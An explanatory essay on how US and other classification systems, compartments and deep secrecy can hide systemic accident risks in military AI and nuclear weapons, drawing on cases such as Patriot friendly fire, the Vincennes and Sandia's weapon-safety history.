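# Secrecy and the understanding of systemic risk in military AI and other emerging technologies

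## What is kept secret in defence technology, and who decides?

Governments classify information by formally marking it as secret and legally limiting who may see it. In defence technology, classification commonly covers how weapons work, what they can do, how they perform in tests and where they are weak. Most states have such a system, but the American one is unusually well documented because its rules and some of its statistics are public. More than 4.2 million Americans held security clearances in 2019, according to *Secrecy's End* (Hathaway, 2021), a law review article on how the system grew.

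Secrecy markings are meant to deny information to adversaries, but they also keep it from engineers, scholars and officials elsewhere who might notice a danger in it. A hazard is a condition that can cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so. For example, an AI targeting aid might pick out vehicles in a drone's video and rank them as likely targets. If it tends to mistake farm tractors for rocket launchers when the sun is low, that tendency is a hazard from the day an army installs the software. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when an operator approves a strike on a tractor, sees a child climb down from it, and cancels the strike.

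Systemic risk is the risk of harm from interactions among many systems, organisations or states, and it cannot be found by examining any one of them alone. Suppose two rival armies deploy such aids, and each aid treats a sudden scattering of the other side's vehicles as a sign of attack. Even if both aids work as designed, a false alarm on one side could set off movements that alarm the other. Neither army would find this problem by testing only its own aid.

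### Levels and the legal test

American secrecy rules come mainly from presidential orders, with little set by statute outside the nuclear field. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still defines the rules, as confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), an August statement by the head of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system.

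An official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, it falls under one of the order's listed subjects, and the official can identify damage to national security that would reasonably follow from disclosure. The listed subjects include weapons systems, technology that bears on national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. A flaw that endangers a weapon's own users is often one that an enemy could exploit, so a description of the hazard can meet the legal test without anyone abusing the rules.

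The level depends on how much damage the official expects:

- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

No scale separates "serious" from "exceptionally grave" damage, so the classifier has to judge. Other states draw the lines differently. Since 2014 Britain has used three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret. Official covers most routine government business, so almost every government document has a level. China's state secrets law also has three levels, and a 2024 revision added "work secrets", a category for matters that are not state secrets but that officials still may not release.

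### Original decisions and copied markings

An "original" classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection, and few US officials have the authority to make one. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), which has the latest annual figures, counts 1,661. There were 4,132 in 2001, according to *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004), a historian of science's study of the secrecy system.

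Most other people with clearances classify "derivatively", which means that when they summarise or reuse secret material, they carry its marking into the new document. That document takes the highest level of anything it draws on. Almost all growth in classification comes from these derivative decisions. In 2001 agencies reported about 261,000 original decisions and 32.8 million derivative ones, a ratio of about 126 to one. The last government-wide counts, for 2017, were 58,501 and 49 million, more than 800 to one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 article by Lauren Harper, explains that the oversight office has published no such totals since, because the agencies' data were too poor to use. The 2017 ratio may therefore be unreliable too.

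Derivative classifiers work from security classification guides, which list the secret items in a programme and the classification level of each. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, reported that more than two thousand guides were in use when the 2009 order was new. A mistake in a guide is repeated in every document that relies on it. In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides from the Commerce and State departments and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and found deficiencies in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the user. At one agency with a sound guide, none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

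Nuclear weapons information falls under separate laws, the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954. It is secret from the moment someone writes it down, without anyone having to classify it or state a reason, and the secrecy has no expiry date. Galison notes that if he thought of a new way to channel X-rays inside a hydrogen bomb and wrote it down, he would, strictly speaking, have no right to possess the page. Techniques for separating isotopes become secret only once they show reasonable potential to yield practical quantities of bomb material.

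To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know", which the document's holder judges. Some material is restricted further to a compartment, a closed group of people cleared for that particular body of information. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect their sources and collection methods, and the Pentagon restricts some weapons work in a similar way, through "special access programs".

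Below all this is controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but which the government still withholds from general release. It includes technical, commercial and personal data that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects. Executive Order 13556 created the category in 2010 to replace agencies' inconsistent markings and help them share material. By the end of fiscal 2024, only half of agencies had finished writing their policies for it. The Defense Department had finished, while the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had a target of December 2029. The order remains in use, and the Information Security Oversight Office (2026) issued new guidance under it in September. The marking alone is not grounds for refusing a request under the public-access laws, which have their own exemptions. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified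 records from public-access laws* (2026) reported that the Pentagon asked Congress in July 2026 for authority to withhold such material from requests under those laws.

### One test report, from writing to filing

Suppose an American team runs operational tests on the imagined targeting aid, meaning tests under realistic conditions with the troops who will use it, and discovers the problem with tractors. A test officer writes up the problem in December 2026.

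By then an original classifier has already made most of the decisions, in the programme's classification guide. A 1999 Pentagon handbook that Galison quotes lists questions for whoever writes such a guide. The writer considers whether the government owns or controls the information, whether it falls under a subject that may be classified, how much damage disclosure would cause, if any, and what foreign states already know. Another question is what secrecy would add to the "net national advantage", for instance by protecting surprise, lead time or a weakness. As Galison sets them out, these questions cover the gain from secrecy but not who might be safer for knowing the information. In this case the guide leaves the aid's existence unclassified and makes its error rates and known weaknesses Secret for 25 years.

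The test officer, as a derivative classifier, marks each paragraph. The description of the test range is unclassified, some of the contractor's engineering data is controlled unclassified information, and the finding about tractors is Secret, so the whole report carries a Secret banner. A block on the front lists the officer, the guide and the date secrecy ends. The officer files one annex separately because it compares the aid's choices with images from a sensor that belongs to a compartment.

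The programme office, the testers and the commanders concerned can read the main report. An engineer on another service's drone programme might hold a Secret clearance and use image software from the same supplier, but she would see the report only if someone who holds it agreed that she needed it. She would not know to ask for it, because she would never have heard of it. She could read the annex only if its managers admitted her to the compartment. University researchers would see neither the report nor the annex.

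A reader with a security clearance who thinks a classification marking is too high may challenge it, first within the agency and then before an interagency appeals panel. The panel received only one such challenge in fiscal 2024, from someone at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the agency's decision but told the agency to mark individual portions more precisely.

Release takes longer. The 2009 order adopted the principle that no information may remain classified indefinitely, which the Federation of American Scientists singled out as one of the order's outstanding features. If the report is a permanent historical record and no exemption applies, it will be declassified automatically on 31 December 2051. Exemptions can extend that to 50 or 75 years. Agencies may not be ready even as the deadline approaches. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president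 and Congress, says in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that key records on the attacks of September 2001 are still classified, although their 25-year review is near and the commission that compiled them had wanted them released.

A member of the public could ask for a review sooner, and could appeal a refusal to the same panel. In fiscal 2024 the panel ruled on 14 such appeals, closed 44 more without a ruling and had about 1,200 waiting. One of the cases it decided, on American involvement in Laos in 1961, had a case number from 2014. In August 2026 more than 1,200 appeals were still waiting, and the Information Security Oversight Office said more than half of them were there because agencies had missed their own deadlines for a decision.

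### How much is secret, and how much needs to be

Even the people who run the classification system are unsure how much material is classified. Galison estimated in 2004 that there was five to ten times more of it than of the open literature that reaches libraries. He took the 33 million classification decisions of 2001, assumed ten pages for each, subtracted what agencies declassified, and arrived at about 250 million new secret pages a year, while Harvard's libraries were adding about 60 million. He also compared four million clearance holders with 500,000 American college professors. The accumulated totals he gave are closer, with 4 to 8 billion classified pages since 1978 against some 7.5 billion pages in the Library of Congress. His large multiple therefore depends on the yearly flow and the head count, and he warned that nobody had a good idea of the true number. Page counts are also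 a poor measure of knowledge. When the oversight office inspected one agency that had reported hundreds of classified documents, most were email replies and forwards.

Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the legal test, or classifying it at a higher level or for longer than the test requires. The most commonly cited estimate is that 50 to 90 percent of classified material is overclassified. Hathaway traces this range to a 2016 hearing at which Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the House oversight committee, said that estimates put between 50 and 90 percent of classified material as "not properly labeled". Chaffetz, a politician, was summarising other people's estimates, and mislabelled material may still need to be secret. The lower figure resembles one from J. William Leonard, then director of the oversight office, who told Congress in 2004 that over half of the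 information should not be classified "while it may meet the criteria for classification". Leonard was better placed than almost anyone to judge, but he was judging what is wise to keep secret. Under the strict definition, information that meets the criteria is not overclassified.

Inspections provide more reliable figures, but on narrower questions. In fiscal 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office checked 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34 percent of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which has no bearing on whether the content deserved protection. The appeals panel's record is more relevant to that question. Of the 33 documents it reviewed that year, it released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 secret. But these were documents that someone had thought worth appealing over, so they may not be typical. Some were also decades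 old, and a document that is harmless now may have been sensitive when it was new.

No audit supports a figure of 50 percent, let alone 90. The claim that there is a great deal of overclassification is much less controversial. People who have run the system say so, and the oversight office lists it among the longstanding problems in its letter to the president. Even a good measurement of the overall share would be of limited use for studying hazards, because it would include material that conceals no danger, such as the Top Secret "Merry Christmas" email that Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency, complained of receiving.

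### Why officials mark high, and what they may not hide

Hathaway argues that the incentives almost always favour classifying over not classifying, and higher levels over lower ones. An employee who marks a document too low and lets a secret out risks their career and possibly prosecution, while the harm from marking it too high falls on people who will never know about it. The 2009 order provides for sanctions against officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify in breach of its terms, but in daily work the millions of people who make these choices in seconds are under pressure to over-classify.

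Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon launched a pilot programme in October 2026 that uses AI to manage classification. The accompanying memo blamed "dysfunction" on outdated procedures. Such a tool might reduce careless marking, but if it works from deficient classification guides, it will apply their faults more consistently than people do.

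The order sets one limit that bears directly on accidents and failed tests. Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. This limit is hard to apply because a breach depends on the classifier's purpose. The finding about tractors would embarrass the office that bought the targeting aid, but it would also show an enemy how to disguise rocket launchers. An official could sincerely give the second reason for marking it Secret, and an outsider who suspected the official of preventing embarrassment would have no document to use as evidence.

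Courts seldom check whether classification is justified either. Hathaway found that no court had done so in prosecutions under the Espionage Act, the 1917 law that the government uses to punish leaks. As an example of the harm this can do, she cites the Pentagon's decision in 2017 to classify overseas troop numbers that it had routinely published before. A lawsuit eventually forced their release. The numbers showed that troop levels in Iraq had not fallen until the very end of President Trump's first term, and that the promised full withdrawal from Syria had not taken place.

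## How does secrecy reduce what can be known about systemic risk?

Secrecy can hide a systemic risk when the evidence for it is spread among many people who are not allowed to compare what they know. The argument for this starts from a general claim about technology that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He expects "complex, opaque, novel, and interactive technologies", such as AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems, to produce accidents, sabotage and emergent effects. An emergent effect is behaviour that nobody designed and that arises only when parts work together. Danzig holds that nobody can reliably estimate the resulting risks, and he sees no way to eliminate them or even stop them growing.

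Danzig thinks the usual safeguards do little against such accidents. Deterrence discourages attacks but can't prevent malfunctions. Rivals soon acquire the same technologies and may spend less on making them safe. He also sees little and declining benefit in keeping a "human in the loop", a person who makes the final decision to use a weapon. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, a news article based partly on an interview with him, explains that most of what pilots, captains and missile crews know about a battle reaches them through software, so they have little else to check its advice against. Testing is also incomplete, because no exercise can fully reproduce what an enemy will do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI (2025), later raised a similar concern about nuclear command, where AI could make the information people rely on less trustworthy.

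None of this depends on classification. These technologies would be hard to understand even if every document about them were public. A critic of secrecy has to add further steps, and the whole argument then runs as follows:

1. Complex military technologies will sometimes fail or interact in ways their designers did not foresee.
2. Nobody can reliably estimate these risks in advance, so people learn about them largely from experience: accidents, near misses, tests and comparisons between systems.
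3. Classification limits who may see the records of that experience, and who may compare them.
4. Some hazards therefore go unrecognised, or people recognise them later than they could have.

Danzig's pessimism is a problem for the case for openness, because opening the files would achieve little if even someone with access to all of them could not estimate the risks. That case depends on more records making an estimate better, even if they never make it reliable. How much better depends on the type of hazard. AI is a hard case because its workings are difficult to inspect even for people with full access. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this opacity combined with government secrecy the "double black box".

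### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Safety scholars have long disagreed about whether experience can make complex technology safe. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, is the pessimistic view. It applies to systems whose parts interact in complex ways that operators cannot easily foresee and are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes the resulting dilemma. Tightly coupled systems need central authority because small mishaps escalate quickly, but complex systems need decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment. No organisation can fully meet both needs, so some accidents are unavoidable.

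High reliability theory is the rival of normal accident theory. Its proponents studied organisations that run hazardous technology with few accidents, such as the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. They credit these safety records to deference to expertise, a habit of learning from failures, and authority that moves between the centre and the front line as the situation requires.

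If Perrow is right, better access to records would not prevent every accident, but it could help a government estimate how often to expect one and decide whether a system is worth having. If the high reliability school is right, safety depends on learning from failure, so secrecy does direct harm when it stops reports from reaching those who could use them. But submarine crews, one of the school's own examples, work in one of the most secretive parts of any navy. Their record suggests that an organisation can learn well despite classification if information moves freely among the people inside it.

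### Accident records that nobody pools

A crew can easily blame a single malfunction on a tired operator or a loose cable. If the same malfunction recurs, they have reason to suspect a fault in the design. People are more likely to notice the recurrence if they have records from more operations.

As an illustration, take a weapon with a fault that appears on average once in 1,000 operations. Ten units have the weapon and each operates it 300 times a year. If *p* is the chance of the fault in one operation and *n* is the number of operations, the chance of seeing the fault at least twice is:

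1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

For one unit, with *n* = 300, this gives about a 4 percent chance of seeing the fault at least twice that year. The unit has a 74 percent chance of never seeing it and a 22 percent chance of seeing it once. The chance that at least one of the ten units sees it at least twice is about 31 percent. If the units pool their records, *n* rises to 3,000, and the chance of at least two sightings is about 80 percent.

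The gap between 31 and 80 percent means that in almost half of all years, the ten units together see the fault at least twice but no unit sees it more than once. Each commander honestly reports an isolated malfunction, and the pattern would be visible only in a combined file that nobody has made. A unit relying on its own records would need ten years to gather what the combined file would contain after one.

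The calculation assumes that the fault is equally likely in every operation and that every crew notices it and describes it in the same terms. In practice, crews miss things, and two units may record the same fault under different names. The records can be pooled without being published, since a single office with access to all ten sets would get the full benefit. The example is therefore an argument against classification only where markings, compartments or the need-to-know rule prevent such an office from getting the records.

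The American space shuttle program offers a possible example. *Secrecy and safety in complex technological systems* (2021), a post on a personal blog, draws on a history of energy by Richard Rhodes to compare two missions. In 1988, mission STS-27 carried a classified reconnaissance satellite, and launch damaged the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. Because of the secrecy, the crew could send only low-quality encrypted images of the damage to the ground. In 2003, debris struck another shuttle, Columbia, during launch, and it broke up on re-entry, killing all seven people aboard. The post suggests that secrecy on the earlier flight may have kept NASA from learning lessons that could have helped. The link is speculative. Engineers could examine the tiles after the 1988 mission landed and had 15 years to learn from them, so the encryption limited what they knew during the flight much more than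 what they could learn afterwards.

### Interactions between compartments

Pooling helps with a fault that repeats. To foresee a hazard that arises between two different systems, someone has to know about both.

Compartments can sharply reduce the number of interactions between systems that anyone can study. A military force with 40 systems has 780 possible pairs of systems (40 × 39 ÷ 2). Suppose the force divides its systems among eight closed compartments of five and admits nobody to more than one. Each compartment contains ten pairs, so only 80 of the 780 pairs fall inside a compartment, and nobody may study both systems in any of the other 700. The loss is even greater for interactions among three systems, because only 80 of the 9,880 possible trios fall inside one compartment.

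These figures describe an extreme arrangement. Most pairs of real systems never affect each other, and the managers who draw up the compartments may put closely connected systems together, in which case the 80 visible pairs could include most of the important ones. Some people also belong to several compartments, and someone admitted to two could examine 25 more pairs than two people who each know one. But managers can group systems by their interactions only if they already know which ones interact, so the interactions they haven't foreseen are the most likely to cross a boundary.

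When several American Patriot air defence radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Ding explains, their pulses could produce false tracks of ballistic missiles, known as "ghost tracks". Such tracks played a part when a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. Testing one radar alone would not have revealed the problem. Compartmentalisation did not cause it, since all the radars belonged to the same type of system and the same army operated them. The case is evidence that harmful interactions occur and are hard to predict, but it does not show that secrecy makes them more common.

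Ordinary bureaucracy can also divide knowledge. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Danzig complained that the US armed services each concentrate on their own domain and that nobody gives enough weight to the computer networks that run through all of them. He blamed budgets, promotions and professional habit, so these divisions would remain even if officials removed every secrecy compartment.

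### Fewer people to check the work

A classified design has fewer reviewers than a public one, and they are more likely to think alike. In a 1989 essay, "The Weapon of Openness", the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued broadly against secrecy in technology. According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a later commentary, he argued that secrecy does more harm than good in the long term, even in a contest with an adversary, so open societies will tend to develop better technology than secretive ones. He wanted policymakers to lean strongly towards openness even when secrecy was tempting in the short term.

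Pozen (2010) argues in the law review article *Deep Secrecy* that even perfectly virtuous people who keep a secret may debate less, overlook important facts and reinforce their existing biases. Who the reviewers are can matter as much as how many there are. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Adding a few Justice Department lawyers to the group could change the outcome, because their training and duties lead them to ask whether the plot is legal. By the same reasoning, one specialist in how tired people read screens might contribute more to a weapon's safety than ten more engineers from the office that built it.

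An audit of the US Navy's Aegis system, which helps warships track and engage aircraft and missiles, shows that independent reviewers can identify unrealistic testing. Auditors from the General Accounting Office, which investigates spending for Congress, gathered evidence on Aegis and five other systems between September 1987 and March 1988. According to Ding, they criticised the realism of the tests because threats came only from a predictable area and crews could tell that a test was about to begin when other aircraft left the range. The auditors also wrote a classified version of their report, and people familiar with it confirmed that the sea trials did not resemble challenging combat.

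The public version appeared in July 1988, three weeks after the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The auditors had access to what they needed, and nothing in Ding's account suggests that classification delayed their report. Their work supports Kantrowitz's general point about independent checks. It also shows that a government can arrange such checks without publishing everything, provided the reviewers do not answer to the programme they are reviewing.

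### Rivals' systems

Even if a military shared all its records internally, it would still lack its rival's. If two rival states have 40 systems each, there are 1,600 possible pairs with one system from each side, compared with 780 pairs within each force. Neither state can test the cross-border pairs directly, so each depends on intelligence about the other's systems. Intelligence services are better placed to learn what a weapon can do than how it behaves when it malfunctions.

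Danzig's main historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. Breaking Defense recounts how the European powers combined railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation on a scale nobody had tried before. The chance to deploy a huge army before the enemy was ready put pressure on every government to move first. When the German emperor asked whether he could fight Russia without also attacking France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. The danger came from how the countries' plans interacted, so no general staff could have identified all of it from its own files.

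A modern version of the problem is how a state should interpret an accident. In the ChinaTalk interview, Danzig described a sudden cyber attack by an AI system. The victim might be facing a deliberate attack, a malfunction, or the equivalent of a laboratory escape, in which software got out before anyone meant to use it. Each calls for a different response, but the victim would know too little about the attacker's system to tell which had happened, and the state responsible might not be sure either.

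Governments also have stronger reasons to keep secrets from rivals than from anyone else. A state that disclosed its weapons' faults to an enemy would have no guarantee of learning about the enemy's in return. Reforming one country's classification rules would therefore leave most of this gap in place. Designers can partly address it by considering how their work looks from abroad. The director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used a checklist for new programmes that included the questions of how foreign intelligence might misinterpret them and how to reduce that risk.

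### Deep secrets

Outsiders must know that information exists before they can ask for it, estimate it or protest when officials refuse to release it. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction between "deep" and "shallow" secrets in 1988 for disputes between private parties, and Pozen adapted it to governments. He defines a secret as deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders cannot learn about, check or influence how the group uses the information. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding something relevant and have some ability to estimate what it is.

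Most secrets lie somewhere between these extremes. Pozen judges depth by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret can also be deep for one group and shallow for another. Anyone who knows that the army has the targeting aid imagined in the previous section can infer that it has an error rate, so the rate is a shallow secret. The aid's tendency to confuse tractors with rocket launchers in low sun is a much deeper one, because an outsider would hardly think to ask about it.

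Whether a secret is shallow or deep depends partly on how one describes it. Almost nobody would guess the aid's specific fault, even though everyone would expect it to have some. Pozen calls this the problem of specification, and his example is the atomic bomb. Americans expected their government to develop weapons during the Second World War, so the existence of a new weapon was a shallow secret, but hardly anyone outside the programme could have anticipated a nuclear one. He admits he has no general rule for choosing the right level of detail.

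The depth of a secret affects how well researchers can study hazards. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that people using the Freedom of Information Act, the main American public-access law, find it difficult to request records they do not know exist. Shallow secrets are much easier to obtain. Researchers who know what is being withheld can also look for a substitute. If an army refuses to release the error rate of its targeting software, a university laboratory can build something similar and measure how often it fails. But it would have no reason to test for a dangerous interaction with a system it had never heard of.

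Pozen's concept of deep secrecy covers only part of the problem, because it applies only when someone is keeping a secret. It can explain why outsiders fail to ask about hazards that insiders have already found. In the illustration with ten units, however, nobody is hiding the recurring fault, since nobody knows that it recurs. Unpooled records and closed compartments can explain why insiders miss hazards of this kind.

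### Do insiders already know more?

Defenders of the present system can reply that the people inside it have far better evidence than anyone outside, including test results, maintenance logs and the weapons themselves. The historian Galison compares those who study the open world to people in a "modest information booth" with their backs to a vast classified empire. If his estimates of its size, given earlier, are even roughly right, a cleared expert should usually be better than an outsider at finding hazards, even if a few more documents were released.

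This objection is strong for a fault within one system, because the engineers who built the targeting aid can run it on a million images, which a professor with a redacted summary cannot do. It is weaker for systemic risk, because a government may hold every fact needed to recognise a hazard while no employee is allowed to read more than a few of them. In the example with 40 systems, the government holds the information on all 780 pairs, but its staff can study only 80 of those pairs.

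Some insiders also complain about this. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, called excessive classification "an impediment to our ability to conduct our operations", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Risk Avoidance* (2017). Hyten was talking about operations in general, not accidents, so his remark is only indirect evidence, but it does show that secrecy hinders people with clearances too.

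The objection also affects which remedy to choose. A central office of cleared experts could pool accident records and look across compartments without releasing anything to the public. It would do much less to address the shortage of reviewers with different backgrounds, and would reveal almost nothing about rivals' systems.

### Other causes of accidents

The more damaging objection is that people often know about a hazard and fail to fix it. Ding, a political scientist, examined three American accidents and one success, and he traces the accidents to how the military buys software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials first write the requirements, contractors then design and build the software, and the troops who will use it comment only near the end, when the basic design is fixed and changes are expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributes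 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the earliest phase, when developers work out the concept.

His clearest example comes from the Gulf War of 1991. A Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators found a timing error in the Patriot's software that made it track missiles less precisely when it ran for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as a priority because they thought crews were unlikely to leave the computer running for so long.

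The specialists lacked an accurate picture of how soldiers used the system, which Ding attributes to the distance between the Army's users and the contractor, Raytheon. Information failed to reach the right people, as the argument about secrecy would predict, but finding this fault did not require access to compartmented information, and Ding does not identify classification as the barrier.

The later Patriot accidents follow a similar pattern. Operators and pilots knew before the 2003 war that the system had trouble telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and the problem had appeared in training exercises. Operational testing had also shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile aimed at its radar. Nobody corrected that error or covered it in the crews' training. Three of the system's 12 engagements in the war were friendly fire, which killed three airmen. A Pentagon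 advisory panel wrote in 2005 that it was still puzzled about why the identification problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

Research on civilian disasters supports the same conclusion. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes a review of more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters, from Bhopal to Fukushima, in which organisations had suppressed signs of danger. It lists more than thirty causes, including "no bad news" cultures, pressure for short-term profit and weak channels of communication. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that cold weather increased damage to the rubber seals in its boosters, but managers still launched it at 2°C. The review supports the idea that blocked information leads to disaster, but formal state secrecy is only one way to block information. Because the review covers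 only disasters, it also cannot show how often organisations conceal a risk without causing one.

Good design can prevent accidents whether or not the public knows about it. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) credits conservative engineering, and keeping unnecessarily complex software out of critical functions, with preventing nuclear catastrophe in the past. Ding's successful case is software that the US Air Force used to plan the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users throughout, and when the number of flights overloaded the program, they made several repairs within 12 hours. This was a single 17-day operation, so it provides little evidence about long-term safety, but faster feedback clearly helped.

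These causes can operate alongside secrecy. For example, poor procurement can create a hazard, and secrecy may then keep someone with the power to act from hearing about it in time. To show that secrecy contributed to a particular accident, an investigator would have to identify someone who could have recognised or fixed the problem and establish that classification kept the information from them. The available evidence does not show this for Dhahran.

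Official inquiries often fail to look for such a person. Ding notes that military officers usually staff investigation boards and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The 153-page Pentagon report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. To go beyond such reports, Ding used recently declassified documents, archived discussions among computer specialists, and interviews with contractors and military officials. He left out accidents in other countries partly because he lacked comparable access to records and witnesses. He presents persuasive evidence that procurement mattered more than people had thought in the cases he studied, but scholars cannot yet compare those cases with accidents whose records remain closed.

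## Did secrecy slow the recognition of accident risks in nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are an unusually good case for testing whether secrecy hides a technology's hazards from the people responsible for it, because the American government has declassified many of its Cold War accident records. Historians can use them to compare what weapon designers, military commanders and the public knew at the time.

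Much of the evidence concerns Sandia, a government laboratory in New Mexico that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, including the switches that prevent an accidental detonation. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) recounts the lab's safety work from 1949 to 1996. William Stevens led much of that work before he retired in 1985. The journalist Eric Schlosser drew on this history for *Command and Control* (2013), a book about nuclear weapons accidents, and also obtained records that Stevens had never seen.

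Stevens wanted the history to circulate widely among weapons specialists, but reviewers thought it too detailed, so he prepared a classified version and a shorter one. The Energy Department later raised the shorter version to Secret as well, according to the National Security Archive (2022). The Archive, a research group, requested the shorter version in 2014 and published a redacted copy in 2022. It questions whether the deleted passages are sensitive, since officials had first marked the text at a much lower level.

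### What Sandia's engineers could see

In 1962, after establishing that radio and radar transmissions might set off small explosive devices used in some switches, Sandia's engineers searched the whole stockpile for any weapon in which this could lead to a nuclear detonation. Secrecy did not hinder the search, because the laboratory could examine every design. The engineers found one type of bomb with the fault, and it went out of service while they replaced the device.

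They knew much less about what happened to the weapons once the armed services had them. Schlosser obtained a formerly secret 225-page Defense Department list of about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967. According to *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser showed the list to Stevens and to Bob Peurifoy, another leading safety engineer at Sandia. Neither had seen it before, and they had never heard of many of the events.

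Many entries were trivial, but some were not. Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013), another interview with Schlosser, mentions a missile crushed by an aircraft carrier's elevator, a warhead blown off its missile when corrosion set off explosive bolts, and smoke pouring from a warhead after a short circuit. The Pentagon had considered hundreds of incidents too minor to report to Sandia's safety staff. The services decided what to report, and they judged it differently from the engineers. A lack of clearance is unlikely to have been the main barrier, since Stevens and Peurifoy both worked on secret weapons.

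Sandia had some information about accidents. A report it ordered in 1970 found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in significant incidents or accidents between 1950 and March 1968. The Pentagon's public list has 32 accidents for 1950 to 1980, but the two figures are hard to compare because one counts weapons and the other counts events that meet a narrow definition. Schlosser says that 16 of the 32 could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Yet the list omits a fire at Lakenheath air base in England in January 1961, which engulfed a hydrogen bomb under a fighter. The American and British governments both denied that the fire had happened.

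Designers needed a good count of accidents because the total risk depended on how many weapons were involved in accidents as well as on how the weapons were designed. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons matters, set a limit of 1 in a million on the chance that a warhead would detonate in any one accident. The previous requirement used the same figure, but it was unclear what the figure applied to. Walske pointed out that if it applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a risk of about 1 in 100. Under his standard, 32 weapons in accidents would carry a combined risk of about 1 in 31,000, and 1,200 weapons a risk of about 1 in 800. These two combined risks are only illustrative, since older weapons did not have to meet the standard and many incidents put little stress on the weapon.

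Definitions could also keep a serious near miss out of the accident statistics. In 1962 a crew overseas unloaded four hydrogen bombs from an aircraft and found their safety switches in the armed position. Paul Souder, a Sandia engineer, spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut that had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the cockpit control. The Defense Department did not count the event as an accident, so it had no obligation to send a response team.

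Schlosser's best example of harm from compartmentalization is from the 1950s. Nobody had consulted the weapon designers, who did not know that crews were taking nuclear weapons out of bunkers and loading them onto aircraft that stood ready for take-off. A weapon that is safe in a bunker may not be safe on a bomber speeding down a runway.

Stevens puts more weight on how the laboratories were organised. He thought designers did not fully appreciate the danger of accidents until about 1967, partly because neither Sandia nor the other laboratories had anyone whose job was to act as a "conscience" for weapon design. He also supported some secrecy. In 1961 he recommended restricting military manuals because they described weapon circuits in such detail that they could help someone set off a weapon without authority.

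### POPCORN

POPCORN was the name for the concern that one nuclear weapon's accidental detonation could set off others nearby. A nuclear weapon contains conventional explosive that compresses its nuclear core. In normal use the explosive goes off at many points at once, but a crash or fire might set it off at a single point. In 1960, after a question from a military nuclear agency, scientists at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory studied what such a detonation would do to other bombs on the same aircraft. They concluded that it could set off the other bombs with certain designs, and extended the work to weapons in storage and transport.

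Testing a single bomb would not have revealed this hazard, and a security measure made it worse. Troops overseas had explosive charges for destroying their weapons if an enemy was about to capture them, and firing those charges was one way a POPCORN detonation could start. In 1964 the Army became concerned about destroying many weapons at one site. Sandia offered to develop a firing system that would put delays between the charges, and it evaluated prototypes, but no one accepted the offer.

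Stevens later watched troops rehearse the procedure at bases in Europe. He admired their efficiency but was astonished, on reflection, at the damage a real mass destruction would do to the surroundings. He admits he knew nothing at the time about how plutonium spreads. In 1975 Los Alamos took up POPCORN again, and a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that oversaw the weapons laboratories, warned that "there may be a problem".

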